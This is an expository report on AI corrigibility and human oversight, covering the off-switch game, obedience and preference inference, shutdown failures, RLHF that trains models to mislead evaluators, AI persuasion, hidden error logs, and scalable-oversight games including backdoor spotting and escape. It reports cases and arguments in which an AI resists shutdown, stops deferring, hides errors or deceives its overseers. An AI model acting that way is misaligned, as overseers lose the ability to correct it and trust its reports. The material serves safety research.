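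*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. None of them depends on how often the AI's programmers are right. A corrigible AI tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

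### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an AI would have a reason of its own to leave its off switch alone. Their model has one human and one AI. The AI's goal is to get the human what she wants, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her is *U*, and it has three choices:

- act at once without giving her a say, which is worth *U*;
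- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- tell her its plan and wait, after which she either lets it act (worth *U*) or switches it off (worth 0).

The human knows *U*, while the AI knows only how likely each value is. Let *q*(*U*) be the probability that she lets the AI go ahead when the action is worth *U*, and let E stand for an average over the AI's beliefs. Then

*gain from waiting = E[q(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).*

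The first term is the value of waiting for the overseer. The second is the value of the AI's best option without her, which is either to act or to switch itself off.

A human who never errs allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting then keeps every gain and avoids every loss, so it is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the AI thinks a gain and a loss are both possible, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

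Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4. Waiting for a human who is always right is worth 8, because she blocks the action whenever it is bad.

Now suppose she errs at rate *e* in both directions, blocking that share of good actions and approving that share of bad ones. Waiting is then worth

*8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 8 − 12e.*

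Waiting is worth more than acting, which is worth 4, as long as the human's error rate *e* is below 1/3. If she is wrong a quarter of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 3 = 5. If she is wrong 40% of the time, it is worth only 3.2, and the AI would do better to act.

### Why a confident AI stops deferring

The limit on *e* depends heavily on how sure the AI is. The table keeps the same gain of 10 and loss of 20.

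| Probability that the action is good | Best value without the human | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Highest error rate worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 (switching off) | 6 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 3.9% |
| 0.998 | 9.94 | 9.98 | 0.4% |

A human who errs 5% of the time is worth consulting when the AI is 90% sure, but not when it is 98% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the AI is certain of an action's value, deferring to the human is optimal only if the human never errs.

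People may also err more in one direction than the other. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that the AI's best choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the human decides correctly in each case. (The theorem as printed contains a slip, but the last line of its proof is right.) In the example with a probability of 0.8, waiting beats acting if

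*4 × share of bad actions she blocks > 8 × share of good actions she blocks.*

Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Waiting for approval from an overseer with that rejection rate would still be worthwhile if she blocked fewer than 6.8% of good actions. An overseer who approves nearly everything offers little protection, but the AI has little reason to bypass her because she rarely blocks good actions.

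Wängberg and colleagues model an erring human as someone who sometimes wants the worst outcome for herself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls this counterintuitive and instead considers people who cannot rank some of their options. With only two options, the calculations give the same result, because there is only one wrong answer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. This β is unrelated to the pessimism level. With a β of 10, she would block the good action in the example 27% of the time and approve the bad one 12% of the time. Waiting would be worth about 5.4, still more than acting.

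If the AI's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

*σ² × S − |μ| × C.*

Here *C* is the probability that the human overrules the AI's best guess, and *S* is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the action's value. The first term is large when the AI is very unsure and her decisions closely follow the action's value. The second term is the loss the AI would expect if she overruled it at random.

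Sometimes a low limit is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the child can hardly judge its driving, so the child shouldn't have an off switch. Designers who want more deference could make an AI less sure of its goal than the evidence warrants, but this makes the AI less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

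### What obedience costs

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives an order on every round but may do something else. They compared a robot that always obeys with one that infers the human's preferences from all her orders so far and takes the action that best satisfies them. They proved that the best preference-inferring robot does at least as well as the obedient one on every round. The two do equally well throughout only if the human never errs, because the obedient robot carries out all her mistakes.

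As the person gives more orders, the second robot comes to obey only those that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying. It also takes longer to reach that point, because a careless person's orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

These results assume that the robot's model covers everything the human cares about. Suppose a delivery robot judges routes only by length and noise, and can choose a short quiet route, a long loud one, or one exactly halfway between them on both counts. Its owner orders the middle route because it avoids a playground. No weighting of length and noise makes the middle route better than both others, so the robot treats her order as a mistake.

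In simulations, robots whose models left out something relevant obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should give a robot a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

The damage from a wrong assumption about how often the human errs can depend on how the robot infers her preferences. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the preferences that make her past orders most probable. In Milli and colleagues' model, a robot using this method takes the same actions whatever error level its designers assume. The theoretically best robot's actions can change with the assumed error level, because that level determines how much weight it gives her orders relative to its prior beliefs.

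Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to check its model of human preferences. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds, say, and notes whether each order makes sense given the preferences it would infer from that order alone. If many orders do not, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. The researchers expect robots eventually to choose when to obey, but say that for now designers should make sure robots "err on the side of obedience".

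### When the AI's own goal is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines errors in the AI's program. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an AI learns what a human values by interacting with her. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, depending on which of two equally likely sets of preferences she has, and a safe action is worth 1. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, and the AI expects +54 where the true value is −50.

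The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it calculates that the action is worth at least 2. The −50 outcome occurs in 5% of games and lowers the average payoff by 2.5 per game, which is more than the human can hope to gain from the other games. Adding a shutdown command doesn't change the AI's action, because even if it infers her exact preferences from the command, it still calculates that continuing is worth 54 to her.

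If the programmers hard-code the AI to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys. She then wins 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the AI finds a way to avoid the situation in which the command works.

Carey also tried rewarding the AI for shutting down. A large reward made it shut down even when it was working properly. A reward equal to what it would have earned by continuing made it indifferent between shutting down and continuing, so even a trivial benefit, such as reusing the button's parts, was enough to make it avoid the button.

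The same kind of error can defeat the check that Milli and colleagues propose. If an AI's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, every order seems to confirm that model, and the AI may take the bad action indefinitely. Carey therefore recommends a shutdown module that is small enough for people to verify and that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong. Carey considers such a system feasible but does not build one.

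Later work describes more ways the original result can fail. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not learn people's actual preferences. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), deference in the off-switch game requires the AI to have well-calibrated uncertainty about its goal and to treat the human's interventions as reasonably rational signals of that goal.

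### A human who reasons well but sees less

An AI can also have a reason to bypass a human who makes no errors of judgement. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) assumes a perfectly rational human, but the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. In the main example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has code that suits only one version, and it knows which. The table gives the value of running the code.

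| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always waits for approval, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the AI runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The older code does little harm on the wrong system, so running it gains more when it works than it loses when it fails.

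Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is optimal if the AI's observations add nothing to what the human knows. An AI that can tell the human everything it observes can therefore always defer without loss. If the human's observations add nothing to what the AI knows, the AI never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the system, the AI waited with both types of code when the human could see only the first digit of the version number. When she could see the full number, the AI waited with one type and ran the other immediately, and the average payoff rose from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues do not know how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that a payoff may leave out some of what people want, so the policy with the highest payoff can still be a bad one.

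### The argument for deferring anyway

In all these models, the AI defers only when its own calculation favours deferring. The argument that it should accept correction regardless has three premises:

1. The AI's estimate of how often the human errs may itself be wrong.
2. People may find it easier to correct mistakes made while the AI defers than mistakes it makes after it has stopped deferring.
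3. The human may have the authority to decide, as well as information about what is best.

### How well does the AI know the human's error rate?

An AI that decides whether to wait relies on its own estimates of how likely the action is to be good and how often the human errs. Suppose it estimates a 0.98 chance that the action is good, when the true chance is 0.8, and the human errs 10% of the time. The AI calculates that waiting is worth about 8.8 and acting 9.4, so it acts, even though waiting is actually worth 6.8 and acting 4.

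The AI's error about the action can also distort its estimate of how reliable the human is. If it has a wrong idea of what she wants, it will count her sensible objections as mistakes. Watching her for longer may not help, since behaviour alone does not show which actions are mistakes and which reflect her preferences.

Even a human who never errs may leave an AI unsure of her goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an AI can't be certain of a goal after seeing an action that another goal would also have justified. For example, suppose a person who wants coffee always fetches a mug, while a person who wants tea is equally likely to fetch a mug or a teapot. If both wishes were equally likely beforehand, seeing the person fetch a mug raises the probability of coffee only to two-thirds.

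The objection to this premise is that an AI could allow for its own errors without any special rule. Suppose 1% of AIs of some type are faulty, and an overseer tries to stop 95% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. An AI that she tries to stop has a 16% chance of being faulty. It should accept the order if the harm a faulty AI would do by continuing is more than about five times the loss from stopping a sound one. An AI's estimate can also be wrong because it trusts the human too much.

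This objection works only if the AI's estimate of its own chance of being faulty is roughly right. Carey's AI considered it impossible that its reward function had the wrong sign, so no order could have made it suspect that error. A built-in rule to defer can contain errors too, but designers may find it much easier to check one small module than an AI's entire set of beliefs and goals. The premise is therefore a good reason to defer regardless only if designers can make the rule more reliable than the AI's judgement.

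### Which mistakes can people undo?

If an overseer stops an AI by mistake, she can often start it again. Suppose the human in the off-switch example notices half of her wrongful refusals and then lets the action go ahead at full value. Waiting is then worth 8 − 8*e*, and the highest tolerable error rate rises from 33% to 50%. If the AI is 98% sure, the limit rises from 3.9% to 7.5%. If the AI instead disables its off switch and turns out to be wrong, she may not get another chance to stop it.

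Stopping can do harm, for example when a robot is halfway through an operation. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Carey and Everitt (2023) require an AI to shut down on request, to keep the human informed enough to request shutdown when it would help, and to make sure that shutting down does no harm.

The premise is also much weaker for orders to act. An AI that defers by carrying out a bad action the human approved may still do permanent damage. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. Both are orders to the car, but obeying the child would put someone who can't drive in control.

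Another objection is that an AI may behave cautiously even when it fails to defer. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave extend the off-switch game to 100 rounds. When the human rejects the AI's first proposal and tells it to shut off, the AI learns that the proposal was bad. But it has 99 rounds left to find a better one, so it does nothing for one round and then proposes something else. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", solves this, because she can then reserve the shutdown order for when she means it.

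The AI may also ignore a shutdown order if it knows that its overseer sometimes gives one by mistake, for instance in response to 10% of good plans. If each question takes up her time, it will sometimes act without asking. Freedman and Gleave point out that the rule-breaking agents in their examples mostly pause or become more careful, and are unlikely to carry out a plan the overseer has just rejected.

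But these agents correctly infer from her refusal that the plan is bad. Carey's faulty AI carries on regardless. An AI's failures are therefore most likely to be mild when its goal is roughly right, and strict deference matters most when its goal is wrong.

### Information and authority

In the off-switch game, the AI defers because the human's choice is evidence about what is good for her. A person can also defer because someone else has the authority to decide. A doctor may be sure that a patient is wrong to refuse an operation, and may know far more about the likely result, but should still accept the refusal because the patient has the right to decide about her own body.

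An AI that defers to a human for information about her preferences loses that reason to defer once it has learned everything it can about them, because it can learn nothing new from her orders. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. It may do no harm if the AI has learned her preferences correctly, but if it has learned the wrong ones, it is now confident in its mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a related weakness in their model. An AI with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and only then decide whether to act.

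*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between MIRI, which raised the problem, and the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*. In its example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. The AI has a reason to accept correction about the colour but not about the paperclips.

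Authority gives the AI a reason to defer that does not disappear in this way. One could add it to the off-switch example by giving respect for the human's decision its own value, *k*, so that waiting is worth 8 − 12*e* + *k*. With any *k* above 8, the AI would defer even to someone who was always wrong. But high enough stakes can outweigh a fixed *k*. If the gain and loss were 100 times larger, a *k* of 8 would raise the limit on *e* only from 33.3% to 34%.

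Two designs make an AI defer without relying on the human being right. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference above the AI's task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying. Nayebi proves that a small set of goals ranked this way makes an agent corrigible in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a way to make an AI with any goal accept changes to that goal, whereas the off-switch result requires an AI that already pursues what the human wants.

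The main objection to basing deference on authority is that authority has limits. A patient can refuse her own operation but not her neighbour's, and a plant engineer has no right to order the release of a toxic chemical. Authority can also depend on competence, which is why the toddler has none over the car. Designers would have to specify whose orders count, on which matters, and what condition the person must be in, and the AI would have to recognise these cases correctly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, which leaves room for such limits. But an AI that judges for itself whether the limits apply could again conclude that it need not obey.

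Authority is also a reason to obey even when obeying leads to a worse result, so it doesn't guarantee that the result will be safe. For example, a patient may die because her doctor respected her refusal of treatment.

The three premises make a strong case for accepting an order to stop when stopping is safe and the person giving the order is entitled to give it. They give much less support to the mentor designs, in which the human can also choose what the agent does. A pessimistic agent lets its mentor choose its next action when it cannot rule out disaster, and that action may be irreversible. Even if the mentor is entitled to decide whether to open a valve, for example, opening it is no less dangerous.

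## What happens when the AI is more capable than its overseer?

An overseer can be entitled to decide and still know much less than the AI. The AI may be ahead of her in any of three ways:

- there is a prediction gap if the AI is right more often than she is;
- there is a judgement gap if she cannot tell whether the AI's proposals are good;
- there is a visibility gap if the AI observes things that she does not.

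One gap can exist without the others. A radiologist may be less accurate than a model that sees the same image. A manager may read every line of an AI-written program and still not know whether it is safe to run. A plant engineer may know what to do at any pressure but have no gauge that shows the current pressure.

| | Learning to defer | Human approves or stops the AI | Mentor chooses the action |
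|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gap | The system stops asking | Her corrections may add more errors than they remove | The agent only has to match a mentor it could outperform |
| Judgement gap | Little effect, because the expert answers the case herself | She may approve harmful proposals | Little effect, unless the agent suggests an action |
| Visibility gap | The expert is less accurate, which the system can measure | The AI may look better than it is | She may choose without knowing a fact that matters |

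A mentor who demonstrates needs to know only one safe action, but an overseer who approves has to evaluate the agent's own plan. A more capable agent will more often propose a plan the overseer would never have thought of.

### When the AI is right more often

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

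When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI.

One of the studies they pooled used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People who saw the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

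People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

An overseer whose skill stays the same can also start to do harm as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose she notices 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly "corrects" 5% of its right answers. If the AI is right 73% of the time, she raises accuracy to 91%. If it is right 99% of the time, she lowers accuracy to about 95%, because the AI makes so few errors that she spoils more answers than she fixes. Her corrections lower accuracy once the AI is right more than about 94% of the time.

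Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combinations did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for the new analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves.

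Both analyses measure average performance, such as accuracy or speed, and not the prevention of rare disasters. If an uncorrected error does ten times as much harm as a needless correction, the overseer is still worth having alongside the AI that is right 99% of the time. Per 100 cases, her corrections prevent 8 units of harm and cause about 5.

The analyses also contain little evidence about deferral, where a system decides in advance who handles each case. Only three of the 106 experiments in the earlier analysis assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and they showed no significant gain over the better of the human or the AI alone. In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, but other features of those experiments could explain this.

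A system that follows the ideal rule for deferring avoids the loss by asking less. Take the earlier example of 100 X-rays (15 difficult, 25 moderate and 60 easy), on which the radiologist is right 90%, 90% and 97% of the time. Suppose she now has time for all of them, and the hospital installs better and better models:

| Model's accuracy (difficult, moderate, easy) | Images sent to the radiologist | Expected errors |
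|---|---|---|
| 60%, 80%, 95% | 100 | 5.8 |
| 85%, 92%, 98% | 15 | 4.7 |
| 93%, 96%, 99% | 0 | 2.7 |

Each change reduces errors, so judged by errors alone, the rule is right to stop consulting the radiologist. But with the third model, she no longer checks anything. Suppose a new scanner then lowers the model's accuracy on difficult images to 70% without lowering its confidence. Errors rise to 6.1, more than she would make alone. Sending her the difficult images would cut errors to 3.1, but the system doesn't send them because the model's confidence hasn't fallen.

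The rule stops deferring cases to the human only if the model is better than the human on every type of case it can recognise. An AI in the off-switch game likewise stops waiting for human approval once it is sure enough of its action. The pessimistic agent still hands control to its mentor whenever all its options might end in disaster. The mentor therefore keeps a role even after the agent becomes more capable than she is, but this doesn't make her choice any safer.

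### When the human cannot judge the proposal

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This training rewards answers that look right to people, including some that are wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge the output of two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

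Evaluators approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions, ratings for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
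| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With ratings specific to the task, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. They spent no less time on the answers. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the set-up produced much of this effect. The program that supplied the reward for the story questions never saw the story. The model saw such a short extract that it could not have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases, so it had little to learn except how to make its answers sound right.

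Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general ratings, giving both programs the full story and using a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and increases in reward no longer reduced accuracy. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

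Their criticism concerns why the models became misleading, and doesn't undermine the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the resulting models. Since those models were hardly better at the tasks than before, a judgement gap can widen without any change in the prediction gap. But the evaluators had only minutes, and an overseer with a day to examine a program might do much better.

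### When the AI argues for its proposal

An AI that can explain a plan to its overseer can also persuade her to accept it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' views on British policy in text conversations. The strangers rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

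The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Practising against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters.

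The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with those who had practised against it.

Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up.

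The AI could also change what people did. In another experiment, either the AI or a professional canvasser asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites other work in which AI was more persuasive than paid persuaders and political consultants.

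These listeners were not overseeing an AI. They had little to lose by changing their minds, and the AI was instructed to persuade them. An engineer who has to approve a plan can check claims against her instruments and refuse to be hurried. Knowledge of the subject may help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed listeners and 7.0 among others.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would not protect a plant whose engineer opens a valve a minute after reading the AI's message.

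Designers could limit how much and how fast an AI may write to its overseer, but this might also keep her from getting information she needs. A mentor who reads the instruments and chooses the action herself is less exposed to persuasion, because the agent doesn't have to make a case to her. She loses this protection if she relies on a summary the agent writes.

### When the human sees only part of what happened

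Good judgement is of limited use to an overseer who sees only part of what the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF with such an evaluator. In one example, an AI has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator reads only the log. The AI can run a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second piece, the evaluator can't tell whether the AI never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error.

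Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, not attempting one is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −3 and a hidden failure is worth −4. Half of all attempts succeed. The table gives each policy's true average value, followed by the average estimated by evaluators who suspect there is a hidden failure behind 10% or 90% of silent logs.

| AI's policy | True value | Apparent value, 10% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
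|---|---|---|---|
| Try, and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Do not try | 0 | −0.4 | −3.6 |

The trusting evaluator's feedback trains the AI to hide errors, even though she would value this less if she could see everything. For her feedback to favor honesty, she would have to suspect that more than 75% of the logs that show no errors hide a failure.

Too much suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message unless the AI asks for a long, detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. If she assumes that no message means the AI did nothing, the AI learns to produce the log every time.

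Lang and colleagues define "deceptive inflation" and "overjustification" by comparing a policy with the one that is truly best. A policy shows deceptive inflation if the evaluator overestimates its results by more, on average, than she does the best policy's, and it also looks better to her. It shows overjustification if she underestimates its results by less, on average, than she does the best policy's, but its true results are worse.

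Suppose the policy that looks best to the evaluator isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to her. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best must then show at least one of the two failures. The proof assumes that what she sees is fully determined by what happened, and that she is more likely to prefer whatever she believes is better. Real evaluators are less consistent, so Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

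Designers can try to account for what the evaluator doesn't see. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF never produced the best policy. A version that was given exact information about what the evaluator saw and believed produced it in three of the tests, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

Even perfect knowledge of the overseer's beliefs may not be enough to infer what she wants from her ratings. When an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the AI had arranged to hide errors. Her ratings therefore can't show how much worse she would consider a success with that arrangement in place, and some interpretations that fit all her ratings still favour hiding errors.

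The visibility gap also affects a mentor who teaches by demonstration. Suppose a plant can be in two conditions that look identical on an engineer's panel, and only the agent can read the sensor that distinguishes them. Opening a valve is safe in one condition and fatal in the other, but the engineer opens it in both because she can't tell them apart.

Plaut and colleagues' theorem can still hold for an engineer who sometimes opens the valve at the wrong time, since she acts consistently. But the agent then only has to do nearly as well as she does. Kosoy's theorem excludes her because she enters a trap.

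The pessimistic agent can read the sensor. If its models link the reading to disaster, it will leave the valve shut as long as some other action looks safe. If no action looks safe, it defers to the human overseer, who can't see the reading.

### Can a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system?

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Researchers can't yet test oversight methods on vastly superhuman AI, so they often use a weak model in place of the human overseer and a strong model in place of the superhuman AI.

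*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes an influential early test from 2023, in which Burns and colleagues trained a model at the level of GPT-4 using only answers from a model at the level of GPT-2. The stronger model recovered a substantial part of the difference in performance between the two, rather than simply copying its supervisor's mistakes. For example, if the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong one could reach 90% with perfect training data, a score of 75% would recover half the difference.

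This gives some hope that a capable agent need not inherit every error of the person it learns from, but it has limits that two papers from 2026 try to overcome. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), the weak supervisor's errors often grow worse when cases differ from those in training. The paper proposes keeping only the answers that a separate program predicts are correct. That program examines the weak model's internal activity, which designers couldn't do with a human mentor.

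*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) points out that a supervisor's answers can be systematically wrong on tasks beyond its ability. In the paper's method, the weak model comments on the strong model's work instead of solving or grading the task. Writing a useful comment takes less ability than judging the work, but comments help only if they don't mislead. An engineer who must approve or reject a plan still has to judge whether it is good enough.

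Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how often a weaker model can oversee a stronger one that works against it. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo score on a website where users compare chatbots. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games for each loss.

The researchers had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent. The table gives the estimated chance that the guard succeeds if the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

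| Game | Guard's task | Chance of success | Whose play gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find a hidden killer among them | 13.5% | Guard |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a story | 9.4% | Guard |

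The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed between the two sides would be right about half the time. All four rates fall further with even stronger targets.

These estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Shorter steps are easier, but every step must succeed. Suppose the target is ahead of the trusted model by 500 points in general ability and 300 points in the game, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game for both roles. By Engels and colleagues' formula, a single step succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. With three, the chance that all succeed falls to 16%.

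The guards in these experiments were all AI models, and people might do better or worse. The hidden faults were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people, and role-playing an escape in a story differs from escaping. The experiments therefore don't give a reliable success rate for human overseers. They show that the effect of a capability gap varies with the task, and that in some tasks extra capability helps the side hiding something more than it helps the side looking for it.

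*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that common methods of scalable oversight might not work for superhuman systems. Its open problems include how to measure the reliability of nested oversight and how to keep oversight reliable when people make systematic errors.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. It also reports no known literature on how people could oversee very large amounts of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated research. Methods that use AI to help overseers may change this, but they have to work for people with limited time and incomplete information.

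### What the mentor guarantees still provide

The theorems about mentors still hold when the agent is far more capable than its mentor, but they guarantee only that it will perform at least as well as she does, which may be well below what is possible. If she averages a reward of 0.6 and the best possible policy averages 0.95, an agent that averages 0.6 satisfies Cohen and Hutter's guarantee.

The floor can be lower still, because their comparison starts from situations the agent itself has reached. If the agent has brought a plant into a condition the engineer wouldn't know how to handle, she would do badly from there, and the agent could easily match her. Plaut and colleagues' stricter comparison for irreversible environments avoids this weakness.

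Caution about novelty is the more valuable guarantee here because it works without anyone having to judge the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem implies that, with at least the probability given in the theorem, the agent assigns a worst-case value of zero to any policy at the point where it would cause a given unprecedented event. The event is then of no use to the agent in earning reward, which matters most when the agent is a skilled planner.

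If no one has ever tampered with the engineer's instruments, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably see nothing to gain from being the first, however cleverly it plans.

The precedent theorem's conditions on detecting the event and on the pessimism level apply here too. The theorem also offers little protection against misleading explanations, because explanations have misled people before and another misleading one may not count as a new kind of event.

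Cohen and Hutter also show that the agent will find all its options potentially disastrous only a finite number of times, as long as real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They give no upper limit on that number, and their proof doesn't guarantee that the mentor will understand the situation on those occasions.

Handovers can become harder for the human mentor as the agent becomes more capable. Plaut and colleagues' agent takes only actions its mentor has taken in similar situations. This tends to keep it near conditions she knows, but it gives up much of what a more capable agent could achieve. An agent free to outperform her may run an industrial plant for years at temperatures and speeds she would never have chosen. If it then cannot rule out disaster, she has to take over a plant she no longer understands from an agent that understood it better and still found no safe action.

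## Can oversight be arranged so that one person's failure matters less?

In most of the designs above, each decision depends on one person's answer. An organisation could make that person's mistakes less dangerous by asking several people, giving the overseer better help, or regularly testing whether she still catches problems.

### Several people, shared mistakes

Suppose three people each get 5% of questions wrong, and an AI follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only 0.7% of questions. But if all three get the same 3% of questions wrong, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty manual, and their other mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on about 3.1%. Adding six more such people would cut the majority's error rate from 0.7% to 0.003% when all mistakes are independent, but only from 3.1% to 3.0% when everyone gets the same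 3% wrong.

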